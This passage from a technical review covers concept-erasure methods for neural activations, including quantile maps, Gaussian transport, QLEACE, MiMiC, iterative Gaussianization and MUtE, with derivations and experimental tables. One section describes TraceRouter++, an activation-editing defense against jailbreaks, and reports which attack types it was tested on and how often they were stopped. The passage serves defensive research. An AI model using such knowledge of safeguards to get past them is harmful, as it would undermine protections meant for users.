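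They used five datasets with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles) and CIFARNet, which they built from 200,000 larger photographs in classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. Their main networks were two modern designs, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, in five sizes each. They trained these for 65,536 steps on batches of 128 images. They also trained a third design, RegNet-Y, with a different optimizer to check that the results didn't depend on the choice of optimizer.

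The score was the share of edited images that a network assigned to the *target* class, whose marginals the images were edited to match. Random guessing would score 10%. A network unaffected by the edit would score far lower, because it would still classify the images as their original class.

On CIFAR-10, all the networks chose the target class more often than chance between roughly $2^4$ and $2^{12}$ training steps (about 2,000 to 520,000 training images), with a peak near $2^9$ steps (about 65,000 images). The effect had faded by one-sixteenth of the way through training. The effect of an edit that also transferred the covariances between pixels peaked later, at $2^{10}$ steps, when ConvNeXt assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the target class.

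By the end of training, the networks had become much less sensitive to such edits, and their scores often fell below 10%. They had learned to recognize the original class from structure that the edits left in place. Network size had very little effect on these curves. The decline was small on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, probably because means and covariances alone are enough to generate very realistic images of digits and clothes.

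The researchers also ran the reverse test. They drew each pixel independently from its marginal distribution within a class, which kept the class's marginals but discarded all dependence between pixels. This produces colored noise with roughly the right brightness in each place. Early in training, some networks classified this noise more accurately than real images, but on SVHN no network ever beat chance on it. The researchers suspect that house numbers vary too much in color, font and background for single pixels to reveal the digit. For data like these, per-dimension matching would have little class information to remove.

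Early in training, language models also rely mainly on simple statistics. The study tested EleutherAI's Pythia models on sequences of tokens drawn independently, with the same frequencies as in the training data. The models predicted these sequences best after $2^6$ to $2^8$ training steps, then got worse until about $2^{10}$. They later improved again, apparently because they had learned to pick up the statistics of a sequence while processing it.

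These results support the idea that matching marginals can be enough for a network that relies on low-order statistics. They also suggest that fully trained networks, which erasure usually targets, no longer do. But the edit changed input pixels rather than hidden activations, and it moved one class onto another instead of moving all classes to a shared target. The classifiers had also never trained on edited images, whereas a probe trains on the edited activations, so it can learn to use any class information the edit leaves behind.

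### A defense that left the joint distribution unmatched

A more recent system applies quantile maps to hidden activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceRouter++*, try to protect models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. Their system first selects the dimensions to edit:

1. It finds the layer where harmful prompts first produce a clear change in attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate words to one another.
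2. At that layer, a sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The system picks the features that respond more to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, and then the dimensions that contribute most to those features.
3. It sets these dimensions to zero, measures how much each neuron in the later layers changes, and selects the most affected neurons that are also often and strongly active.

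TraceRouter++ then uses a quantile map to move each selected dimension from its distribution on unsafe inputs to its distribution on safe ones. It leaves all other dimensions unchanged at that point.

Shi and colleagues prove that mapping each dimension separately is the optimal joint transport if the selected dimensions are independent in both classes and the cost is squared distance. They don't expect real features to meet this condition, so they measured the remaining mismatch. Over five runs, the marginal distributions differed from their targets by 0.111% after mapping, while the joint distributions differed by 33.05%. The optimal joint transport cost and the sum of the one-dimensional costs differed by 30.75%. These costs would be equal if safe and unsafe activations shared a copula, so the gap suggests that they don't.

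The 33.05% warrants some caution because part of the joint mismatch may be sampling error. Transport distances between samples in many dimensions are large even when both samples come from the same distribution. Comparing two samples of safe activations with each other would show how much of the mismatch is due to sampling.

The defense worked despite the mismatch. Shi and colleagues tested it on two language models against five kinds of jailbreak, including automatically optimized prompts and prompts that supply the beginning of a compliant answer. The average share of attacks that failed rose from 63.2% to 99.5% on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and from 6.6% to 98.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Accuracy on Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam, fell by only 0.4 and 0.6 points, respectively. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 3.2% to 3.5% for LLaMA3 and from 1.2% to 2.3%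 for Mistral.

The quantile maps may contribute little to the system's success. Its predecessor, *TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), introduced earlier in the year, selects dimensions in nearly the same way but uses no transport. It multiplies each selected dimension by $1-\lambda$. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best setting was $\lambda = 2$, which reverses the sign of the values instead of shrinking them. *TraceRouter* reported that this simpler edit stopped 99.6% of attacks on LLaMA3 and 98.8% on Mistral, as good as the newer system. When the researchers repeated the test with five runs for the newer paper, the simpler edit stopped 99.2% and 97.8%.

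The newer paper compares several other edits on LLaMA3:

| Edit | Attacks stopped (%) | Global-MMLU-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 71.5 |
| LEACE | 69.0 | not given |
| Quantile maps on randomly chosen pathways | 62.8 | not given |
| Suppression of the selected pathways | 61.4 | not given |
| Hard intervention on the selected pathways | 74.2 | 71.4 |
| Linear steering on the selected pathways | 97.4 | 70.5 |
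| TraceRouter, repeated | 99.2 | 70.7 |
| TraceRouter++ | 99.5 | 71.1 |

The choice of dimensions matters. Quantile maps achieved nothing on random pathways. Starting from the layer with the largest attention change instead of the first clear peak lowered the score from 99.5% to 84.8%. On well-chosen dimensions, replacing linear steering with quantile maps added 2.1 points for LLaMA3 and 3.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that also accepts images. The difference was much larger on Stable Diffusion, where quantile maps stopped 99.3% of unsafe images and linear steering stopped 72.2%, fewer than the 82.2% without any edit.

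The results for suppression are hard to reconcile. Suppressing the selected pathways slightly weakened LLaMA3's defenses, to 61.4%, and amplifying them raised the score to 75.8%. Yet TraceRouter, which is also supposed to suppress harmful pathways, reached 99.2% in the same paper. The two tests may have used different strengths or selected different dimensions. The transport step adds 38 points if the baseline is 61.4%, but only 0.3 if it is 99.2%.

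The fairest comparison is with the complete predecessor, because both are working systems. Across all the language, multimodal and image tests in the newer paper, TraceRouter++ beat the predecessor's average scores by 0.3 to 2.9 points and lost slightly less general ability. These gains are small, but many scores are so close to 100% that there is little room for larger ones.

These results don't show that harmfulness can no longer be predicted from the activations. The published algorithm applies the same maps to every activation without checking whether the input is safe, and it leaves the unselected dimensions unchanged. Like AcT, it is meant to change how the model's fixed later layers respond, and a joint mismatch of 33% evidently doesn't prevent that. LEACE's poor result also illustrates the difference between removing information about a concept and changing the model's response, since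 making the concept linearly unpredictable did little to stop the attacks.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested per-dimension matching directly, by applying a single pass of exact quantile maps to a language model's activations and then training a nonlinear probe on the result. The experiments with AcT and TraceRouter++ measured the models' behavior, and the image experiments used classifiers trained on unedited data. Simai and colleagues list Feldman and colleagues' repair among the methods that don't guarantee protection against nonlinear probes, but that claim is about guarantees rather than measured results.

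In the closest study, *MUtE*, Saillenfest matched each dimension of BERT and other embeddings to a standard normal, separately for each class, and tested the results with neural-network probes. But the procedure rotates the axes before every pass and repeats until a probe's accuracy on held-out data levels off at that of always guessing the largest class. This took 70 passes for gender in the BERT biographies, 100 for gender in GloVe word embeddings, and 150 each for dialect in tweets and religion in online comments.

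One pass was therefore probably not enough on any of these datasets, though the counts don't show how much of the concept remained after it. The maps used predicted classes instead of true ones, so some later passes may have been needed to compensate for wrong predictions.

For the BERT biographies, the missing figure could be anywhere from 53.5%, the accuracy of guessing without the activations, to 99.4%, the accuracy of a nonlinear probe on the unedited activations. Measuring it would take little more than sorting 1,536 lists and training one probe.

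## Matching covariances as well, and the risk of class-specific maps

A single pass of quantile maps leaves the covariances between dimensions unmatched, and a linear probe can detect that difference after the network's next layer. The direct remedy is a map that combines dimensions, instead of treating each one alone, to give every class the same mean and full covariance matrix. Like the quantile map, it needs a separate version for each class, and experiments with image classifiers show that class-specific maps can make the class easier to learn than it was in the original activations.

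### The Gaussian transport map

Let a class have mean $m_P$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_P$, and let the target have mean $m_Q$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_Q$. The Gaussian transport map is

$$T(x) = m_Q + A\,(x - m_P), \qquad A = \Sigma_P^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\,\Sigma_Q\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2}.$$

The square root of a covariance matrix is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is the covariance matrix. The covariance of the output is $A\Sigma_P A$, and substituting the formula for $A$ gives $\Sigma_Q$. In one dimension, $A$ is $\sigma_Q/\sigma_P$, the slope of the Gaussian formula in the comparison with AcT.

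If both distributions are Gaussian, $T$ is the optimal transport map for squared distance. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* notes that the formula is useful well beyond that case. It gives any distribution with finite variances the target mean and covariance, and it does so with the least average squared movement. To see why, pair each activation $X$ with any output $Y$ that has the target mean and covariance. The average squared distance is

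$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = \|m_P-m_Q\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_P + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_Q - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on the pairing. The two covariance matrices limit how large it can be, and $T$ reaches the limit.

The two Gaussian classes with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, which quantile maps left untouched, are an easy case for this method. The matrix that moves the first class onto the second is

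$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 5/3 & -4/3 \\ -4/3 & 5/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map shrinks the activations by a factor of 3 along one diagonal and stretches them by a factor of 3 along the other. The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so the classes' distributions become identical.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, one class takes the values −1 and 1 and the other mostly takes 0, but both have the same mean and variance. The Gaussian map so changes nothing, whereas quantile maps with random tie-breaking completely remove the difference between the two distributions.

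### What each method equalizes and what it needs

| | Quantile maps, one per dimension | Gaussian map |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | Equal | Equal |
| Covariances between dimensions | Not in general | Equal |
| Skewness and higher moments of one dimension | Equal | Not in general |
| Mixed moments of order 3 and above | Not in general | Not in general |
| Erases the class completely if | All classes share a copula | All classes are Gaussian |
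| Numbers to store per class, for $d$ dimensions | About $1{,}000\,d$ | About $d^2$ |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. When the Gaussian formula mapped {0, 1, 2, 3} toward {0, 0, 1, 7}, its outputs were still evenly spaced, while the target has one value far above the rest.

With scikit-learn's default of 1,000 quantiles, the Gaussian map and the quantile maps need equal storage at about 1,000 dimensions. Llama2-7b has 4,096-dimensional activations, which take about 17 million numbers per class for the Gaussian map and 4 million for the quantile maps. Computing $A$ takes on the order of $d^3$ operations. For images, storage and computation quickly become prohibitive. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions, so each covariance matrix has about 150 million entries, and doubling the image's width and height multiplies the computation by 64. *Neural Networks Learn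 Statistics of Increasing Complexity* stopped at this size, and standard software had crashed on larger matrices in its early experiments.

The Gaussian map also needs more data. For the one-dimensional CDFs, 2,200 examples per class were enough. With that many examples, if BERT's activations were Gaussian, random matrix theory predicts that the sample variance would range from about 0.17 to 2.5 times the true variance, depending on the direction. Estimating the variance to within 10% in every direction would take roughly 320,000 examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the formula can't be applied. The image study had only one to three times as many images per class as dimensions, so it used *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimated matrix toward a simpler one to reduce the error.

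### Steering with means and covariances

Singh and colleagues derived the same map for steering. They first proved that the mean shift is the smallest affine edit that makes the class means equal, which gives a theoretical reason for the common practice of adding a steering vector. They then required equal covariances too, which leads to the Gaussian transport formula. They call the method MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals".

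In their fairness test, they moved the activations for men's biographies onto those for women's, then trained a linear classifier to predict occupations. The table shows the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their occupation correctly (the root mean square over 28 occupations), with overall accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Mean shift | MiMiC |
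|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama2-7b | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

Matching covariances narrowed the gap for all three models with little loss of accuracy. In a second test, on sentiment in tweets written in two dialects of American English, it did not narrow the gap more than the mean shift did. When 95% of the tweets in African-American English were positive, the gap between dialects fell from 0.193 to 0.069 with the mean shift and to 0.086 with MiMiC.

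MiMiC also addresses the tendency of biographies to cluster by gender even after linear erasure. Singh and colleagues prove that, after the edit, the average squared distance between two biographies is the same whether or not they share a gender. In their data, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbors then shared its gender, which is what chance would give. The proof uses only the means and the sum of the variances, so per-dimension matching gives the same guarantee about average distances, but neither method guarantees anything about near neighbors.

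Steering a class requires knowing which activations belong to it. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network that predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy, and moved the activations it labeled as male. To reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Large, they moved an activation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The share of toxic continuations fell from 25% to 16% with the mean shift and to 9% with MiMiC. MiMiC raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only slightly, from 22.6 to 24.2.

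Applying MiMiC to every activation instead reduced toxicity to 3% but raised perplexity to 54.0. Applying the mean shift to every activation gave a much lower perplexity of 23.7. A likely reason is that the shift moves every activation by the same amount, while MiMiC's matrix also stretches non-toxic activations in directions where only toxic ones needed stretching.

### QLEACE, the smallest quadratic eraser

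For erasure, all classes can move, which leaves the choice of the shared mean and covariance open. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, from February 2025, finds the choice that requires the least movement. Its eraser, QLEACE (quadratic LEACE), uses the barycenter of Gaussian distributions that have the same means and covariances as the classes. The barycenter's mean is the weighted average of the class means, and its covariance matrix $S$ is the solution of

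$$S = \sum_k w_k \big(S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_k\,S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

In one dimension, the target's standard deviation is the weighted average of the classes' standard deviations. In several dimensions, $S$ generally has no closed formula, so the researchers find it by repeated approximation. They then compute one Gaussian transport map per class. Ten image classes therefore need ten maps, whereas moving every class onto every other would take ninety.

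The proof that QLEACE makes the smallest possible edit has two steps:

1. Fix any shared mean and covariance. For each class, the Gaussian transport map reaches them with the least movement, whether or not the class is Gaussian.
2. The cost of that movement depends only on means and covariances, so it is the same as if every class were Gaussian. The best shared target is therefore the one that is best for Gaussian classes, which is their barycenter.

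By the theorem on polynomial probes, an eraser blocks quadratic probes if and only if it gives every class the same mean and covariance. So no eraser that blocks these probes can move the activations less on average than this method does, provided every class has an invertible covariance matrix. The covariance matrices for the eight invented biographies aren't invertible, because each gender's activations lie on a line.

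For the two Gaussian classes with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, the maps are

$$A_{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & -2/3 \\ -2/3 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{-} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 4/3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and they give the same result, with the same average squared movement of 0.4, as per-dimension matching after a rotation of 45 degrees. QLEACE reaches it without a rotation. For other distributions, differences beyond the covariances can remain. Saillenfest and Lemberger accordingly describe making whole class distributions indistinguishable as a much stronger requirement than matching means and variances.

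### Approximations that avoid class-specific maps

The same paper offers an approximate label-free version, ALF-QLEACE, which applies the same map to every input. It first runs LEACE to equalize the means. It then compares each class's covariance matrix with the average over classes, finds the direction with the largest discrepancy in any class, and deletes that direction from every activation. It can then recompute the matrices and repeat the step. *MANCE* uses a similar step called CovMatch, which removes two directions at once, before applying a nonlinear eraser.

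Deleting directions can change activations more than necessary and still leave the concept detectable. In the example with correlations of ±0.8, the classes differ equally along both diagonals. Removing one diagonal moves activations by an average squared distance of 1.0, more than twice QLEACE's 0.4, and the best probe is still right 74.2% of the time. Removing the other diagonal as well erases the whole activation.

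A third approach edits the dataset directly. An optimizer adjusts the images to bring the class means and covariances together, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. The optimizer keeps pixel values within their valid range, but it doesn't produce a map that can be applied to new images.

### Training networks on erased images

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* tested these methods by using them to erase the category from images, then training classifiers from scratch to predict the category from the edited images. Each classifier therefore acted as a powerful nonlinear probe.

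The researchers trained plain feedforward networks, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and LeNets, an early type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN. The LeNets and MLPs had matching numbers of parameters. They also trained two modern designs, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, on CIFAR-10. They varied the width and depth of the networks and averaged the results over five random seeds.

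They measured difficulty by *prequential description length*. They trained a network on increasingly large parts of the dataset, recorded its loss on held-out images each time, and took the area under the loss curve. A network that learns the categories from a few examples has a small description length, so successful erasure should increase it.

LEACE increased the description length and the final loss in every setting, by similar amounts across designs and sizes. In the feedforward networks, QLEACE usually increased both more than LEACE did. In Swin and ConvNeXt, QLEACE initially slowed learning more than any other eraser, but the loss dropped sharply after about 16 epochs (passes through the training data). These networks ended with a lower loss than networks trained on the original images.

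The researchers call this *backfiring*. It also occurred in all the two- and three-layer MLPs trained on CIFARNet, so it doesn't require a sophisticated architecture. In another test, the researchers first rescaled every pixel of CIFAR-10 to mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the description lengths.

| Network | Original | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Edited by optimizer | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
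| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

By description length, the same QLEACE edit made the categories much harder for the MLP to learn and about three times easier for ConvNeXt. Swin's description length rose because the measure includes the long period of high loss before the drop.

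The alternatives had milder problems. Direct optimization increased the description length for every design, but in feedforward networks the increase was smaller than with QLEACE, perhaps because some quadratic information survived. ALF-QLEACE mostly had a smaller effect than LEACE alone, even though it includes LEACE. The researchers suspected that deleting high-variance directions partly normalizes the images and so helps training. They tested this on rescaled images, but the results were mixed. ALF-QLEACE had a larger effect than LEACE for the MLP and LeNet and a smaller one for the other two designs.

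The paper's conclusion says that all its quadratic methods backfired, but its detailed results report this only for QLEACE. ConvNeXt's figure for ALF-QLEACE is slightly lower, at 4.92 instead of 5.09, but the difference can't come from added class information because that method treats all classes alike.

### How an eraser can add class information

The *data processing inequality* implies that a map that ignores the label can't increase the information an activation contains about the class. A class-specific map uses the label, so its output can reveal which map produced it, and therefore the class.

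For images, the researchers point to the limits on pixel values. These limits place all the original images in the same box, and QLEACE turns that box into a differently slanted shape for each class. Suppose two classes had the covariances of the ±0.8 example and every value lay between −2 and 2. The map $A_+$ sends the corner (2, 2) to (4/3, 4/3), while $A_-$ sends it to (4, 4). An output of (3, 3) could then come only from the second class.

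A simpler eraser has the same weakness. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a version of LEACE that uses the true label to make a smaller edit. With two equally large classes, it moves each class half of the way toward the other's mean. Take four equally common activations, two from each class:

| Eraser | Class A | Class B | Average squared movement | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (2, 2), (3, 1) | 0 | 75% |
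| LEACE | (2, 1), (2, 2) | (2, 2), (2, 1) | 0.5 | 50% |
| Oracle LEACE | (1.5, 1), (2.5, 2) | (1.5, 2), (2.5, 1) | 0.25 | 100% |

Before the edit, the activation (2, 2) occurs in both classes, so a probe cannot determine the class from it. LEACE makes the classes identical. Oracle LEACE moves the activations half as much and also equalizes the means, but it maps (2, 2) to a different point in each class, so a nonlinear probe can identify the class of every example.

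In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on the output of Oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It therefore recommended ordinary LEACE for training from scratch. It considered Oracle LEACE, which depends on the labels, most useful for editing a frozen model, whose later layers can't adapt to the traces the eraser leaves.

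### The same risk for quantile maps

Per-dimension quantile maps also need the label of every input, so the same reasoning applies to them, although no published experiment appears to have tested whether they add class information. In the example with four activations, they do so even though they match the marginals perfectly. In the first dimension, class A has the values 1 and 2, class B has 2 and 3, and the barycenter is {1.5, 2.5}. The second dimension already matches. Quantile matching therefore makes exactly the same edit as Oracle LEACE, and the best probe's accuracy rises from 75% to 100%.

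Equal *joint* distributions would rule this out, because it would be impossible to tell from the output which map produced it. Equal marginals only guarantee that it is impossible to tell from any single dimension.

In practice, the marginals won't match perfectly either, and the errors can also identify the map:

- **Rounding.** Many models store activations as 16-bit numbers. One common format has only 128 possible values from 1 up to 2. Two class-specific maps send these same values to two different sets of outputs, and if the outputs are stored more precisely, a single entry might reveal the class.
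- **Ties.** Without random tie-breaking, a neuron's zeros can reveal the class, as in the earlier example of toxic comments.
- **Ranges.** A new value falls outside the range of $n$ training values with probability $2/(n+1)$, and clamping then sets it to the target's highest or lowest value. With 100 training examples in one class and 10,000 in the other, an average of about 15 of BERT's 768 entries would be clamped in the first class and 0.15 in the second. A probe could often recognize the class by counting them.

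If a classifier predicts the label from the activation alone, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments and in *MUtE*, the eraser's output depends only on the activation, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the true class than the activation did. The eraser can still make the classifier's prediction easier to read from the output, and it applies the wrong class's map to any input the classifier mislabels.

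Checking for such traces requires a flexible probe trained on the erased activations for long enough. QLEACE would have looked like the most effective eraser in the study if training of Swin and ConvNeXt had stopped within the first 16 epochs.

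## Rotating the axes and matching again

Quantile maps don't remove differences in how dimensions vary together, and covariance matching doesn't remove differences in the shape of the distributions. Repeating the quantile maps along different axes can in principle remove both. Each pass only requires sorting one list of values per class and dimension, not estimating a joint distribution, but the method may need hundreds of passes.

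### Why one-dimensional views are enough

The *projection* of an activation $x$ onto a direction $t$ is the weighted sum $t\cdot x$. Each dimension is one such projection, so a pass of per-dimension matching equalizes 768 of them for BERT. The Cramér–Wold theorem, from 1936, states that two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections are. The proof uses the characteristic function,

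$$\varphi(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,i\,t\cdot x}\big],$$

which determines a distribution completely. For any $t$, this average depends only on the distribution of the single number $t\cdot x$. If every projection agrees across classes, so does $\varphi$, and therefore so do the joint distributions.

If the classes still differ after a pass, they differ along at least one direction, and a rotation can make that direction an axis. For the eight invented biographies, the diagonal is such a direction, because the two numbers add up to 5 for every man and no woman.

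The theorem requires infinitely many directions, but some families of distributions need fewer. In *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (2022), Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford prove that a suitable set of $(d^2+d)/2$ directions is enough for elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussians, and that no smaller number works. For BERT this is 295,296, the number of distinct entries in its covariance matrix. *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (2025) describes a related result, that a sufficiently rich set of projections determines a distribution whose moments don't grow too fast. This justifies using random projections.

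### Rotation-based iterative Gaussianization

Matching along new axes can disturb the match along the old ones. A standard normal target keeps this from undoing the overall progress. Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo (2011), in *Iterative Gaussianization*, developed the standard procedure from an idea that Chen and Gopinath had published in 2000. It repeats two steps:

1. Map each dimension to a standard normal with a quantile map.
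2. Rotate the axes.

Matching removes the marginal terms of the KL divergence from the standard normal but not the dependence term. A rotation can turn some dependence into marginal terms, which the next pass removes, and it leaves the total unchanged because a standard normal looks the same from every angle. If $J$ is the total and $J_j$ the marginal term of dimension $j$, then

$$J\big(x^{(k)}\big) - J\big(x^{(k+1)}\big) = \sum_j J_j\big(x^{(k)}\big) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

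The total therefore never rises. With random rotations, it can stop falling permanently only when the distribution is standard normal, because by the Cramér–Wold theorem any other distribution has some projection that isn't standard normal. If each class goes through this process separately, all classes approach the same distribution, and the concept disappears.

For the two Gaussian classes with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, a 45-degree rotation erased the class in one pass. A 30-degree rotation before every pass takes longer:

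| Passes | Size of the remaining correlation | Dependence in each class | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 79.5% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 68.7% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 60.2% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 55.3% |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 52.6% |

*Gaussianization Flows* (2020) explains that the ideal rotation makes the marginals as far from normal as possible, because the next matching step then removes the most non-normality. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for such axes but is slow. Principal component analysis (PCA) quickly finds axes along which the data are uncorrelated, while random rotations are chosen without using the data.

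Laparra and colleagues compared random rotations, PCA and ICA on 10,000 points from a rotated cube. In 16 dimensions, random rotations needed an average of 139 passes, PCA needed 73 and ICA needed 22. But the ICA run took 77 minutes, while the other two finished in under a second.

When PCA chooses the rotations, the procedure can stop making progress while the dimensions still depend on each other. For example, let $x_1$ be standard normal, and let $x_2$ equal $x_1$ or $-x_1$ with equal probability. Both dimensions are standard normal and their covariance is zero, so neither PCA nor matching changes anything, even though the two always have the same absolute value. Laparra and colleagues never saw this happen with real data, and they recommend a few random rotations as a check.

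### More dimensions need more passes

*On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations* gives the first explicit convergence rates, for Gaussian data. A covariance matrix in $D$ dimensions has $D(D+1)/2$ distinct entries, and each pass can adjust only $D$ scales. An exact match with random rotations therefore takes at least $(D+1)/2$ passes, or 385 for BERT.

An approximate match is also slow. Near the standard normal, the KL divergence is proportional to the sum of squared differences between the covariance matrix and the identity matrix. A random rotation puts an average share of $2/(D+2)$ of that sum on the diagonal, where matching can remove it. The divergence thus shrinks by a factor of about

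$$1-\frac{2}{D+2}$$

per pass. In two dimensions a pass removes half of what remains. In 768 dimensions it removes 0.26%, so halving the divergence takes about 267 passes and reducing it by 99% takes about 1,770.

For some data, the number of passes levels off as dimensions are added. On images of handwritten digits, it grew in proportion to the number of pixels up to a size of 10 by 10, then stayed roughly constant up to 28 by 28. The researchers attribute this to pixels that the others largely determine, which make random projections further from a normal distribution and therefore easier to improve. In a synthetic test where the added dimensions were pure noise, the number of passes kept growing.

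Choosing the rotation from the data can reduce the number of passes needed, but with many dimensions it can also pick out patterns that exist only in the sample. The same researchers drew 60,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, matching the size of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, and still found a direction along which the sample had two clear peaks. A method that reshapes the sample to look normal along such a direction makes new data less normal. The risk is greatest in late passes, when few real differences are left.

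Convergence is less certain for other targets. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes iterative distribution transfer, a 2007 version that accepts any target distribution. It is known to converge for a Gaussian target, but a related procedure used to transfer colors between images may fail to reach its target. Thurin, Boyer and Nadjahi (2026), in *Convergence Rates for Distribution Matching with Sliced Optimal Transport*, study a version that moves points only part of the way, with steps that shrink over time. For one choice of step sizes, they prove that the average squared transport distance over all directions falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of passes. The proof covers only Gaussian data and a standard normal target, and its constants grow with the dimension. In their experiments, which went up to 100 dimensions, the method also converged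 on mixtures of Gaussians.

### Repeated matching to the barycenter

Mapping the classes to a standard normal moves activations further than erasure requires. *Iterative Alignment Flows* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2021) instead maps the classes to their barycenter along each axis. Each pass searches for perpendicular directions along which the classes differ most, then applies one quantile map per class and direction.

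They also tested a single pass along the original axes, which is per-dimension matching with a barycenter target. To measure the remaining mismatch, they sent samples of one class through that class's map and then through the inverse of another class's map, and computed the transport distance between the results and real samples of the other class. The table also includes repeated matching to a fixed uniform distribution.

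| Data | Method | Remaining mismatch | Average squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents in 2D | One pass, original axes | 0.0788 | 0.40 |
| | Many passes, random rotations | 0.0047 | 0.49 |
| | Many passes, chosen directions | 0.0025 | 0.48 |
| | Fixed uniform target | 0.0085 | 1.26 |
| Two MNIST digits | One pass, original axes | 60.0 | 28.1 |
| | 20 passes, chosen directions | 23.5 | 31.7 |
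| | 250 passes, chosen directions | 23.2 | 32.8 |
| | Fixed uniform target | 39.1 | 235.2 |

Repeating the matching removed most of the mismatch left by a single pass, with little extra movement. On the digits, nearly all the gain came within 20 passes. But Zhou and colleagues did not train probes, and with all ten digits they could still see traces of the original digit in the shared space. The results therefore show that the classes matched more closely, but they do not show that the class could no longer be predicted.

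### MUtE

Saillenfest's MUtE ("maximum utility-preserving erasure") applies iterative Gaussianization to concept erasure. It is meant to give each class its own reversible map to one shared distribution, so that no one can infer the class from the erased activation, but someone who knows the class can recover the original activation.

Fitting repeats these steps:

1. Compute the principal axes of one class and rotate all activations onto them. With two classes, odd passes use one class's axes and even passes the other's.
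2. For each class and dimension, estimate the marginal distribution from a histogram with 1,000 bins.
3. Map every dimension to a standard normal, using the histograms of the activation's class.
4. Stop once a probe does no better on held-out data than guessing the largest class.

Alternating between the classes' axes gives each class regular passes that expose all of its covariances. If the classes differ mainly by a shift, their axes are nearly the same, so every pass helps all of them.

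Erasure would work even if each class had its own rotations. The classes would still end up with the same distribution, because rotating a standard normal doesn't change it. But the correspondence between classes would then be arbitrary, so a female nurse's biography might land on the same point as a male architect's. With shared rotations, the first pass mostly brings the classes' medians together, and later passes refine that alignment.

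The correspondence also allows a *counterfactual* edit, which estimates what the activation would have been in another class. If $f_i$ is the map for class $i$, the edit from class $i$ to class $j$ is

$$x \;\mapsto\; f_j^{-1}\big(f_i(x)\big).$$

It erases the class and then reverses the other class's map.

### A classifier chooses the map

MUtE fits the maps with the true labels. New activations have no labels, so a classifier predicts each one's class, and the activation goes through that class's map in every pass.

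The convergence guarantee assumes that the classifier is always right. In that case, each class goes through ordinary iterative Gaussianization and approaches the standard normal. When the classifier makes mistakes, part of each class goes through a map fitted to another class, and the output no longer has the intended distribution.

For example, suppose that in one dimension class A is normal with mean −1 and class B is normal with mean 1, both with variance 1. The correct maps add 1 to class A and subtract 1 from class B, after which no probe can beat guessing. The best classifier predicts A below 0 and B above it, and is right 84.1% of the time. If its predictions determine which map is applied to each point, the 15.9% of class A that lies above 0 moves down instead of up. A probe that predicts A for negative outputs is then right 63.6% of the time, so the first pass removes much, but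 not all, of the class information.

Saillenfest expresses the damage to class $i$ in one pass as a penalty that reduces the progress toward the standard normal:

$$E_i = \sum_{k\neq i}\int_{\Omega_k} p_i(x)\,\log\prod_{d}\frac{p_{i,d}(x_d)}{p_{k,d}(x_d)}\,dx .$$

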